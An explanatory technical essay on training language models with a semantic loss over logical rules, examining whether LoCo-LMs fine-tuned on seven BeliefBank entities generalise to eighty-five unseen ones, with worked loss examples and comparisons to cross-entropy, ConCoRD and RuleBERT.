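# Whether fine-tuning on some facts lets a language model generalise logical structure to entities it has never seen

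## What it means to generalise to an unseen entity

A language model generalises to an unseen entity when it applies what it has learned about some things to something its training left out. Suppose a researcher trains a model on the facts "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross can fly", and on the rule that if something is a bird, it can fly. The researcher then asks whether a sparrow, which appeared nowhere in that training, can fly, and the model answers yes. Something may have carried over from the albatross, but the answer alone doesn't show what, or whether anything did.

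In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) wanted to stop models from contradicting themselves. When they asked Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, whether an albatross is an organism, it answered "true". It also answered "true" when they asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Nobody can write down every fact about every creature, so a fix for such contradictions is far more useful if it also works for entities outside the training set. They trained on seven entities and tested on eighty-five, including the sparrow, robin, penguin and tulip.

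An *entity* is the thing a fact is about, and a *property* is what the fact attributes to it. "An albatross is a bird" becomes the pair (albatross, is a bird) with the value true, while "an albatross is a flower" becomes a pair with the value false. A *rule* links facts, as in "if X is a bird, X is an animal", where X can stand for any entity. The "if" part is the *antecedent* and the "then" part is the *consequent*. These example facts and rules come from the dataset in *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021). To find out what a model holds true, a researcher turns the fact into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is an albatross a bird?" Researchers call the model's answer its *belief*, a term that doesn't imply inner conviction.

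Language models go through at least two rounds of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in the process it learns a good deal about things such as sparrows. In *fine-tuning*, a researcher trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Both rounds adjust the same internal numbers, the model's weights. When the model processes the word "sparrow", it uses those weights to compute a vector, a long list of numbers that is its *representation* of the sparrow in that sentence. Researchers often compare two such vectors, u and v, by their *cosine similarity*, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

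Calanzone and colleagues computed cosine similarities between the vectors for their training and test entities, assuming that similar things tend to share properties. They cautioned that it is unclear whether two vectors are close because of the relevant features. "Albatross" and "sparrow" might be close because both animals fly, or because both words appear in similar sentences.

### Three senses of "unseen"

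*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, described the test entities as unseen at training time. "Training" here meant fine-tuning. Sparrows and tulips are common in pretraining text, which matters. Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw, a question-answering model, on their statements without training it on any of them, and it accepted about 98% of the true ones. They found this unsurprising because pretraining text probably contains sentences as simple as "eagles can fly".

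A model can therefore have already learned the answer for an entity that is absent from fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, avoided this by giving familiar entities made-up labels. They fine-tuned models to label Paris and other European places "crab" and Asian places "zebra", then tested them on held-out places such as Munich. The models had learned about Munich in pretraining, but they cannot have learned there that its label is "crab".

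"Unseen" has a different meaning when the entity appears in fine-tuning with its antecedent but not its consequent. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) invented a set of people and gave both a city and a language for some of them, but only a city for the rest. For example, the training data stated that Raul lives in Paris, and the researchers then tested the model on which language Raul speaks.

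The third possibility is an entity that exists only in the prompt, the text the model reads when someone questions it. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) introduced creatures with invented names and compared "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with the same passage using "penguin" in place of "robin". A model passed if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after the robin passage. Such a test doesn't change the model's weights, so anything the model learns about this particular wug comes from the prompt.

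Success in one of these settings implies little about the others, because each requires something different of the model. The answer about the sparrow may already have been in the weights before fine-tuning. For Raul, fine-tuning has to store a new antecedent in a form that the model can later combine with a rule when the question doesn't mention the antecedent. For the wug, the question states the antecedent, and the model only has to connect it with what it knows about robins.

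Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, measured part of this gap by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. One dataset described fictional celebrities, and it always gave the name before the description for those who appeared in the test. When the model had to pick the right name from a description, it scored close to zero after fine-tuning but close to the maximum with the dataset in the prompt. But in another dataset, built from nonsense words, some categories came with only one fact, the parent category they belong to (the equivalent of "dogs are mammals"), and the model had to infer the rest. It did poorly on these categories after fine-tuning, and putting the documents in the prompt instead barely helped.

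### What must follow and what usually follows

"If X is a bird, X is an animal" has no exceptions, but "If X is a bird, X can fly" has many. *Know your exceptions*, a 2024 paper on knowledge representation, lists the obvious ones: penguins, ostriches and emus. The two rules have the same form but support different kinds of inference.

Mehri and Schütze define *entailment* as the case where anyone who accepts the known facts must accept the new one. They contrast this with *statistical generalisation*, where the new fact usually holds. Their example is Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. A reader would assume that French is her native language, and each further detail makes the assumption safer, but none guarantees it.

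Philosophers and linguists have studied the same contrast through sentences such as "birds fly", which they call generics. A generic can be true despite exceptions, and its truth does not depend only on how many members of the kind fit it. For example, "Canadians are right-handed" is false as a generic even though most Canadians are right-handed (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Reasoning with generics differs from deduction because it is not monotonic. In monotonic reasoning, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one may conclude that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, one has to withdraw that conclusion, because information about the narrower kind overrides information about the wider one.

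"Sparrows are birds, birds fly, therefore sparrows fly" is a reasonable inference but not a valid deduction. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on twenty such patterns. Several of the strongest models handled many of the patterns well, but most of the 28 either failed to distinguish default inference from deduction or treated generics as if they began with "all".

Training on rules treats each rule as a strict logical constraint, which a model violates whenever it accepts the antecedent and rejects the consequent. A model that correctly answers "yes" to "Is a penguin a bird?" and "no" to "Can a penguin fly?" therefore violates the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly". These answers raise the model's *factuality*, its agreement with a reference list of facts, but lower its *self-consistency*, the share of applicable rules that its answers do not violate.

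The reference list can also contain errors where a rule has exceptions. Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts by hand and derived the others by applying the rules to those labels. They called the result "silver" rather than gold because the rules do not hold for every entity. For example, applying the rule that birds can fly would wrongly label a penguin as able to fly. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct rules, and they warn that training on wrong ones can damage both consistency and fluency.

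### Four ways to get the sparrow right

A model can conclude that a sparrow can fly in at least four ways, only one of which uses the rule. These methods give different answers to harder questions. The table shows the answer each would give for a penguin and for a wug, an invented bird about which the model has read only that it is a bird.

| Why the model says a sparrow can fly | Can a penguin fly? | Can a wug fly? |
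|---|---|---|
| It knew this from pretraining | No, if it also knows about penguins | No stored answer, so no firm prediction |
| It says yes to "can fly" for anything | Yes | Yes |
| It treats sparrows like albatrosses | Yes, if it represents the two birds as similar | Depends on how close the wug's representation comes to the albatross's |
| It applies the rule to "a sparrow is a bird" | Yes, unless it also has the exception | Yes |

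Prior knowledge is the simplest explanation for apparent generalisation. A model that answers yes for the sparrow and no for the penguin may have learned a rule and its exception, or it may just have learned two separate facts before fine-tuning. Questioning the model both before and after fine-tuning exposes most such cases. Using an invented name is a stronger check, provided the model has no existing associations with it. Because "wug" appears on Wikipedia and people commonly draw the wug as a bird, Misra and colleagues repeated their tests with newly generated nonsense words. The models kept the same preference on 80% of items on average.

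Some models agree with statements indiscriminately. Macaw accepted nearly all the true statements in BeliefBank, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and one of the false ones was "A poodle is a bathroom". It would have scored very well on a test containing only true statements. A tester can detect this bias by describing the wug as a hammer and asking again whether it can fly. A narrower version of the bias is *property-only guessing*, where a model answers from the property in the question and ignores the entity. Fine-tuning can also push a model towards the opposite bias. When Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Macaw on labelled facts without rules, about nine in ten of those facts were false, and the model drifted towards answering "false" to any statement. A model with this bias correctly rejects "A penguin can fly" but also rejects "A sparrow can fly", which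 is true.

Resemblance is harder to rule out, partly because Calanzone and colleagues hoped for it when they developed LoCo-LMs (for "logically consistent"), their name for models trained with their method. They expected a model that had learned the albatross rule to infer that a cockerel can fly, because a language model represents the two birds as similar. Cockerels are poor fliers, but the mechanism is plausible. Every question passes through the same weights, so a change made for the albatross can also shift answers about entities with similar representations. This mechanism doesn't require the category "bird". It should shift answers about penguins as well as sparrows, and perhaps penguins more, since penguins and albatrosses are both seabirds.

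Models have trouble telling similar things apart. Misra and colleagues found that the models they tested usually attributed a property to the right owner when the alternative was unrelated, as with a lion and tea for "is a mammal". Accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points when the alternative was similar, as with a walrus and a shark. The invented bird does not cleanly separate resemblance from the rule either. A model has no particular reason to represent a bare nonsense word as similar to "albatross", but the sentence "a wug is a bird" may well cause it to do so. Resemblance and the rule would then both produce the answer "yes".

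To apply the rule, the model must recognise that a sparrow is a bird, then infer that it can fly. The answer should therefore depend on the category. If the prompt says the wug is a fish, the rule no longer supports a yes, however much the wug otherwise resembles an albatross. A model that follows the trained rule faithfully will also say that penguins can fly, an error that a model relying on memory avoids. Mehri and Schütze cite a 2024 survey by Chang and Bergen, which reported that early language models could not reliably infer "robins can fly" from "a robin is a bird".

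The wug experiments show how easily word association can be mistaken for reasoning about a new entity. Across 22 models, Misra and colleagues found an average accuracy of 69% on the wug passages, where chance is 50%, and 67% on the underlying comparison, "a robin can fly" against "a penguin can fly". When a model got the underlying comparison wrong, it still got the wug version right 41% of the time, so it was reaching correct conclusions without the fact they depend on. The researchers then added a distracting sentence, giving "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", and asked which of the two creatures can fly. Average accuracy fell to 47%, close to chance. The largest model in the main test had six billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so these percentages may not apply to newer models. The distractor is still a useful control, because a simple association between "robin"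 and "fly" is not enough to pick the right creature.

A model that infers the consequent from the antecedent for a new entity may be following an arbitrary pattern. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with made-up pairings, such as one between the country a person lives in and the programming language they use. The models extended these pairings to new people too, though less reliably than they extended the real link between cities and languages.

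## How a model is trained on rules as well as facts

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches facts one at a time. A researcher asks the model "Is a daffodil a flower?" and adjusts its weights to make the correct answer more probable. The adjustment reduces a *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, where p is the probability the model gives to "yes". Each statement contributes its own term, and no term links being a flower to being mortal. A model can therefore learn that a daffodil is a flower and still answer "no" when asked whether it is mortal.

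To train on rules, Calanzone and colleagues used the *semantic loss*, which scores several answers together. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had introduced it in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* for other kinds of neural network, including image classifiers. One of their experiments used only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, many more unlabelled images, and a rule that exactly one of the ten digits applies to each image. A network trained on the labelled images alone reached 78% accuracy, and adding the semantic loss raised this to 98%. The rule penalises the network for spreading probability across several digits, which let it learn from the unlabelled images even though the rule doesn't reveal which digit each one shows.

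### From a rule to a loss

A general rule, such as "if X is a flower, X is mortal", has to become a statement about particular things before a model can train on it. Calanzone and colleagues replaced X with each training entity for which they had a label for the antecedent or the consequent. In this way 2,224 general rules became 14,005 specific ones about seven entities. For each specific rule, training goes through five steps:

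1. Ask the model about each fact in the rule, in separate prompts, and read off the probability that it answers "yes".
2. List every combination of true and false for these facts, and keep the combinations that satisfy the rule.
3. Multiply the probabilities within each of these combinations, then add up the results. The total is the probability that the rule holds.
4. Take minus the logarithm of that total. This is the loss.
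5. Work out how the loss would change with each weight, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

In symbols, for a rule α about facts whose "yes" probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on:

L(α) = −log Σ [ Π pⱼ (for facts true in z) × Π (1 − pⱼ) (for facts false in z) ]

The sum runs over every combination z that satisfies α, and the logarithm is natural. The formula treats all the probability that the model doesn't put on "yes" as belief that the fact is false, even if some of it is on words that don't answer the question.

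The prompt contains only questions about the daffodil, not the rule. The rule determines how the model's answers are scored during training. After training, the rule is no longer used, and the model answers questions like any other language model.

### A worked example

Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether a daffodil is a flower and 0.4 when asked whether it is mortal.

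| Flower? | Mortal? | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |

The three satisfying rows add up to 0.46, so the loss is −log 0.46 = 0.777.

Only one row breaks the rule, which gives a shorter expression for the same total. If a is the probability of the antecedent and c the probability of the consequent, the rule holds with probability P = 1 − a(1 − c), and L = −log P. Differentiating gives the gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each probability:

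∂L/∂a = (1 − c)/P = 0.6/0.46 ≈ +1.30

∂L/∂c = −a/P = −0.9/0.46 ≈ −1.96

Training moves each probability against its gradient. This raises the model's probability that a daffodil is mortal, as intended, but also lowers its probability that a daffodil is a flower, which was correct. Either change reduces the conflict, and the rule doesn't specify which probability is wrong.

How far each probability moves depends on where it starts. The model computes a probability from an internal score, and a change in the score has less effect when the probability is near 0 or 1. Multiplying the gradients by a(1 − a) and c(1 − c) accounts for this and gives +0.12 for the antecedent's score and −0.47 for the consequent's. In this example the model would mostly learn that daffodils are mortal. But if it started with probabilities of 0.2 for "flower" and 0.1 for "mortal", the gradient for the antecedent's score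 would be eight times as large as the one for the consequent's, and the model would mostly learn that a daffodil is not a flower.

### Fixing the antecedent as true

Calanzone and colleagues recognised in the 2024 version of their work that the plain rule can harm factuality, because it also holds when its antecedent is false. They fixed this by adding the known fact to the rule, which becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". Only the first row of the table satisfies this, so the loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02. The gradients are now −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11 and −1/0.4 = −2.50, so training raises both beliefs.

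This is the same loss that ordinary fine-tuning would give. Since 0.36 is 0.9 × 0.4, its negative logarithm splits into two parts:

−log(0.9 × 0.4) = −log 0.9 − log 0.4 = 0.105 + 0.916 = 1.02

Those are the cross-entropy terms for "a daffodil is a flower" and "a daffodil is mortal", both labelled true. Xu and colleagues showed that this holds whenever a rule leaves only one possible combination, and Calanzone and colleagues call this case "a special kind of cross-entropy". If the antecedent is known to be false, the two remaining rows add up to 1 − a, so the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for an antecedent labelled false and does not depend on the consequent.

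For the training entities, the rule supplies the consequent's answer. A researcher could get almost the same training signal by applying the rule by hand, adding "a daffodil is mortal: true" to the dataset, and fine-tuning as usual. The emphasis would differ, because in rule training a fact that appears in fifty rules counts fifty times. A LoCo-LM that answers correctly about a daffodil's mortality may simply have learned that answer. It also has an advantage over a model fine-tuned only on antecedents, which never receives the consequents. The fairer comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the antecedents and every consequent the rules imply.

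Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measured the information in a rule, in bits, from the share of all combinations of truth values that satisfy it. A plain implication excludes one combination in four and carries only 0.415 bits. Fixing both facts excludes three in four and carries 2 bits, the most that any satisfiable rule about two facts can carry. The factual variant therefore gets most of its information from the label on the antecedent. Richardson and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why cross-entropy works so well, and they doubt that replacing it with weaker rules would give a stronger training signal. They did not train any models to test this.

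### Negation and the combined rule

The negation rule requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" to "Is an albatross an organism?" and q the probability that it answers "yes" to "Is an albatross not an organism?" The rule holds with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

A model that tends to answer yes to both questions might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. The rule then holds with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and the loss is 1.35. At first the gradients lower both probabilities, but q falls faster. Once q falls below 0.5, the gradient on p changes sign and p starts to rise. The model ends up correctly answering yes to the first question and no to the second. If it had started with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the same process would have led it to deny that an albatross is an organism. Training on the negation rule therefore reinforces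 the answer the model was initially more confident in, whether or not it is true.

The loss also pushes the model towards certainty. If p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation, but the loss is still 0.545. It reaches zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

Calanzone and colleagues also trained models on a combined rule that joins the factual implication to a negation rule for each of its two facts. For the daffodil, the combined rule covers four questions: whether it is a flower, whether it is not a flower, whether it is mortal and whether it is not mortal. When the antecedent is true, only one of the sixteen possible combinations of answers satisfies the rule ("yes, no, yes, no"), so the loss again reduces to ordinary labels, one for each question. The loss doesn't reduce to a label for every question when the antecedent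 is false, because the rule then leaves open whether the consequent is true and requires only that the model's two answers about it be consistent.

### Rules about many facts

Listing combinations becomes impractical as rules include more facts, since two facts have four combinations but twenty have more than a million. No known method can quickly add up the combinations that satisfy a rule for every possible rule. Calanzone and colleagues used existing software to compile each rule into a *circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that gives the exact total without listing every combination.

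Their example joins two rules: "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal" and "if an albatross breathes, it is an animal". Five of the eight combinations satisfy both. A compiler can group them into two cases. Either the albatross is an animal, and the other two facts can take any value, or it is not an animal, and the other two must be false. With probabilities p₁ for "bird", p₂ for "breathes" and p₃ for "animal", the total is

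P = p₃ + (1 − p₃)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The two cases cannot both be true, so adding them does not count anything twice. Each multiplication combines terms that have no facts in common. Evaluating a circuit with these properties takes time proportional to its size. For the BeliefBank rules, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

Some rules remain hard to use after compilation because their circuits are enormous. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had to discard some rules from their benchmark for this reason. They also compared the semantic loss with a stricter method, an output layer that uses circuits to give every rule-breaking combination a probability of exactly zero. The semantic loss only biases training towards a rule, so the finished model can still break it. This helps if the rule is wrong, because the strict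 layer would make some correct answers impossible.

### The independence assumption

Multiplying the probabilities of two answers assumes that they are independent, which rules out some reasonable beliefs. Someone might think an unfamiliar creature is equally likely to be a bird that flies or a non-bird that doesn't. They would be unsure about both facts but certain that, if it is a bird, it can fly. The semantic loss cannot represent that belief because it multiplies the two probabilities of 0.5 and assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including a bird that cannot fly. The rule then appears to hold with probability 0.75, so the loss is 0.288 when it should be zero.

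van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this problem is general. Under independence, the semantic loss reaches its minimum only when the model is certain about some of the facts and those certainties are enough to guarantee the rule. For an implication, either the antecedent must have a probability of 0 or the consequent a probability of 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards a definite answer even when the evidence supports none. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can bias what their models learn.

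Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disputed that independence is to blame. They argued that van Krieken and colleagues had left out half of the loss, the term in the original formula for examples that break the rule. They built a traffic light from two images of handwritten digits, one for the red light and one for the green, with the rule that the two lights cannot both be on. Networks trained on legal and illegal pairs learned to recognise each light, although the pairs were labelled only as legal or illegal. Networks trained only on legal pairs predicted that both lights were off, whatever the images showed.

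Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) objected in their reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, that the traffic-light task has only one good solution, so they chose a task with two. Each network saw a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and had to report whether the digits differed. All 20 networks learned to do this, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The labels were consistent with both readings, and the independence assumption prevented a network from representing uncertainty between them.

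Faronius and Dos Martires's defence doesn't cover the plain implication in a LoCo-LM, because the loss for that implication contains only the term for rules that should hold, and Calanzone and colleagues used no other loss with it. The factual variant mostly avoids the problem. When the antecedent is true, only one combination of truth values satisfies the rule, so there is no uncertainty to represent. But in that case the semantic loss is just ordinary labelling.

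### Satisfying a rule for the wrong reason

The networks that swapped 0 and 1 had learned a *reasoning shortcut*. They satisfied the rule and gave the right final answers, but their intermediate concepts had the wrong meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes such shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective. The loss is already as low as it can go, so more training of the same kind will not remove the shortcut.

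*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a later overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), illustrates the danger with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will always stop when it should, so testing whether it stops will not reveal the error. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency, even at a red light, as long as no pedestrian is on the road, the same network will drive at a pedestrian because it classifies the pedestrian as a red light.

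A model can satisfy the plain implication even more simply by answering "no" to everything, because it cannot break an implication whose antecedent it rejects. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which urges developers to train language models for self-consistency, recommends pairing any consistency objective with an ordinary loss on correct answers "to prevent trivial solutions". One of its formulations adds the two together and weights the consistency term. Xu and colleagues had likewise added the semantic loss to an existing loss. Calanzone and colleagues instead put the known fact inside the rule, which has much the same effect.

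According to the 2025 overview, shortcuts are hard to prevent without labels for the intermediate concepts, and these labels are usually expensive to collect. In a LoCo-LM those concepts are the individual facts, which the factual variant labels only for the training entities. Even for those entities, adding a label that daffodils cannot fly would stop the model from guessing about "can fly" from the property alone, but the model could still rely on resemblance to the albatross.

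Checking the rules for shortcuts in advance is hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of the pedestrian and the red light. It classifies the problem of deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts as coNP-complete, so no known method can solve it quickly for every large set.

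### An earlier approach: stating the rule in the prompt

Before LoCo-LMs, *RuleBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) trained the language model RoBERTa on rules by writing them into its input. Each prompt contained one or more rules in English, some facts about named people, and a hypothesis. For example, a rule might state that two people who have a child together are married, and the hypothesis might be that Laure and Mike are married. A formal reasoning program calculated the correct probability of each hypothesis, and Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to reproduce these probabilities, using 3.2 million examples built from 161 rules. They chose the facts at random so that the model would learn how to apply a rule rather than memorise who was married to whom.

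The rules could also have exceptions. The rule about shared children had a confidence of 0.7, so a hypothesis that followed from it alone received a target probability of 0.7. The training loss was then 0.7 times the cross-entropy for "true" plus 0.3 times the cross-entropy for "false". Allowing exceptions suits real data better than strict implication does, because only 11% of 7,015 rules defined on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, had a confidence above 95%.

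Saeed and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on twenty rules and tested it on ten new ones, comparing it on each with a model fine-tuned for that rule. The general model matched or beat the specialised ones on the five new rules that used familiar relations, such as "parent" and "child". For example, it scored 87% on "if A is B's child, B is A's parent", while the specialised model scored 72%. It did slightly worse than the specialised models on all five rules with unfamiliar relations, but still scored between 80% and 94%.

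RuleBERT learned to apply a rule given in the prompt along with the relevant facts. When a LoCo-LM is asked whether a sparrow can fly, the prompt includes neither the rule nor the fact that a sparrow is a bird, so the model has to rely on what its weights already contain.

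## Results of training on seven entities and testing on eighty-five

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the albatross, computer, ant, adder, ape, cypress and daffodil, then asked them about 85 entities not included in fine-tuning. The 85 comprise 76 animals and nine plants, so most have a relative among the training entities, though none resembles the computer. A few, such as "mammal" and "reptile", are categories.

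### The facts, the rules and the split

BeliefBank supplied both the facts and the rules. To make the rules, Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts and looked them up in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. For example, the entry that dogs have tails became "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They filtered out incorrect rules by hand, which left 1,836 positive rules, whose conclusion is that X has some property. Another 388 rules state that two categories, such as birds and fish, exclude each other, based on the assumption that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy of nouns never overlap.

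The resulting 2,224 rules are part of the training loss, helped to label the test facts, and determine the self-consistency score. A model that has learned the rules will therefore tend to agree with the test labels, even for an entity to which a rule doesn't really apply, so its factuality score partly measures how closely it follows the rules.

Calanzone and colleagues divided the facts into two groups. An antecedent fact has a property that appears in the "if" part of at least one rule, and a consequent-only fact has a property that appears only in "then" parts. For example, "is an animal" appears in the "then" part of "if X is a bird, X is an animal", but a fact with this property is still an antecedent fact if some other rule begins "if X is an animal".

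| | Antecedent facts | Consequent-only facts | All facts | Rules about specific entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven training entities | 796 | 276 | 1,072 | 14,005 |
| 85 test entities | 9,504 | 3,132 | 12,636 | 169,913 |

In the main experiment, two models were trained on the 796 antecedent facts and tested on whether they could work out the consequents. One was fine-tuned on the facts alone with cross-entropy, and the other was trained on both the facts and the rules with the semantic loss.

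### How the scores work

Most BeliefBank facts are false, so a model could get most answers right by always saying "no". Calanzone and colleagues therefore measured factuality with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of accepted statements that are true) with recall (the share of true statements that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always outputs "no" scores zero. If it always outputs "yes", its recall is 1 and its precision is t, the share of true facts in the test, so it scores 2t/(1 + t).

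The self-consistency score considers only rules whose antecedent the model accepts:

self-consistency = 1 − (accepted antecedents with a rule-breaking answer to the consequent) / (accepted antecedents)

Each antecedent counts once for every rule it appears in. A model that answers "yes" to everything never violates a positive rule, so it scores a perfect 1 on these rules without knowing anything. For example, it accepts that a hammer is a bird and that a hammer is an animal, which satisfies the rule that birds are animals. It does violate rules that make categories exclude each other, because it accepts that a sparrow is both a bird and a fish.

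A model that always answers "no" accepts no antecedents, so its self-consistency score is zero divided by zero. If a model answers "no" to nearly everything, the score depends on the few antecedents it still accepts.

### A rival that repairs answers afterwards

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) had already used BeliefBank to test ConCoRD, a method that involves no fine-tuning. ConCoRD collects a model's answers and uses a second model to check whether pairs of statements support or contradict each other. A *solver*, a program that searches for the best combination of truth values, then determines which answers to change.

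Suppose Macaw gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.4, and the second model predicts with 95% confidence that being a bird entails having feet. For each combination of accepted and rejected statements, the simplest form of ConCoRD multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), of the accepted ones. If the combination breaks the entailment, it also multiplies by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

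| Bird? | Feet? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9 × 0.67 = 6 |
| Yes | No | 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 |
| No | Yes | 0.67 |
| No | No | 1 |

Accepting both statements scores highest, so ConCoRD changes Macaw's answer about feet from "no" to "yes". Over the whole test, ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw-Large (770 million parameters) from 0.83 to 0.91 and its consistency from 0.84 to 0.92.

Mitchell and colleagues also gave the solver BeliefBank's own rules instead of the second model's judgements. Consistency was slightly higher, at 0.93, but F1 reached only 0.86. They suggest that detecting relations and discarding the doubtful ones may work better than following the collected rules rigidly. In an earlier system by Kassner and colleagues, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because several weak rules, about traits such as catching mice and having a tail,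 outweighed a stronger one.

ConCoRD has to run its second model and its solver for every batch of questions. Calanzone and colleagues found that this took 3,669 seconds on BeliefBank, compared with 2,405 for a LoCo-LM. Training the LoCo-LM took another 2,124 seconds, so it saves time overall only if it answers more than one such batch.

### Macaw before and after fine-tuning

Calanzone and colleagues applied both kinds of fine-tuning to Macaw-Large. They also trained on random samples of all 1,072 facts, which include some consequent-only ones. These are the scores on the 85 test entities:

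| Method | Antecedent F1 | Consequent F1 | Overall F1 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | not given | not given | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy, antecedent facts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, antecedent facts | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy, 5% of all facts | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss, 5% of all facts | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
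| Cross-entropy, 10% of all facts | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss, 10% of all facts | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cross-entropy, 75% of all facts | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Macaw scored 0.90 on consequents before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the semantic loss raised this to 0.98, while fine-tuning with cross-entropy lowered it to 0.01. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the drop under cross-entropy, so the gap overstates the benefit of training on rules.

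Calanzone and colleagues attribute the damage to the shortage of true facts, which lets a model lower its loss quickly by making "no" more probable for every question. In the 2024 workshop version, they add that this training introduced no knowledge about consequents, so nothing moved those answers back towards "yes". They also counted any malformed answer as "false", which may have made the collapse worse.

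The smaller samples suggest that Macaw hadn't forgotten the facts. Five per cent of the training set is about 54 facts, of which roughly 14 would be consequent-only in a random draw. With that sample, cross-entropy reached 0.78 on consequents. With 10 per cent, or about 28 consequent-only facts, it reached 0.97. Those 28 labels probably stopped fine-tuning from suppressing answers that Macaw could already give, since so few labels about things like albatrosses and daffodils are unlikely to have taught it thousands of facts about 85 other things.

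Cross-entropy on antecedent facts is also a weak baseline because the model trained with it didn't learn its own training data. That model scored 0.46 on the antecedent facts of the seven training entities, about the same as the untrained model's 0.47, while the model trained with the semantic loss scored 0.98. A better-tuned cross-entropy run, or one with equal numbers of true and false facts, might have produced different results.

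Macaw's score of 0.90 before training may partly reflect its tendency to accept statements too readily. A positive rule can only label its consequent "true", so the consequent-only group probably contains many true facts, which would favour a model inclined to say "yes". Macaw did much worse on antecedent facts, many of which are false because they assign an entity to the wrong category.

That's where the semantic loss most clearly improved on the original model, from 0.52 to 0.79. Training on seven entities improved the answers about 85 others, raising overall F1 by 0.15 and self-consistency by 0.16. The result beat ConCoRD on both measures.

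It's much less clear that the rules were responsible, because ordinary labels transferred just as well. The fairest available comparison is with cross-entropy training on 75% of all facts, which also exposes the model to the consequents. That run had an overall F1 of 0.97 and a self-consistency of 0.98, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the semantic loss on antecedent facts. Calanzone and colleagues say that models trained on this much data can "cheat" by learning the consequents directly, but these models learned them only for the seven training entities and still answered correctly about the other 85.

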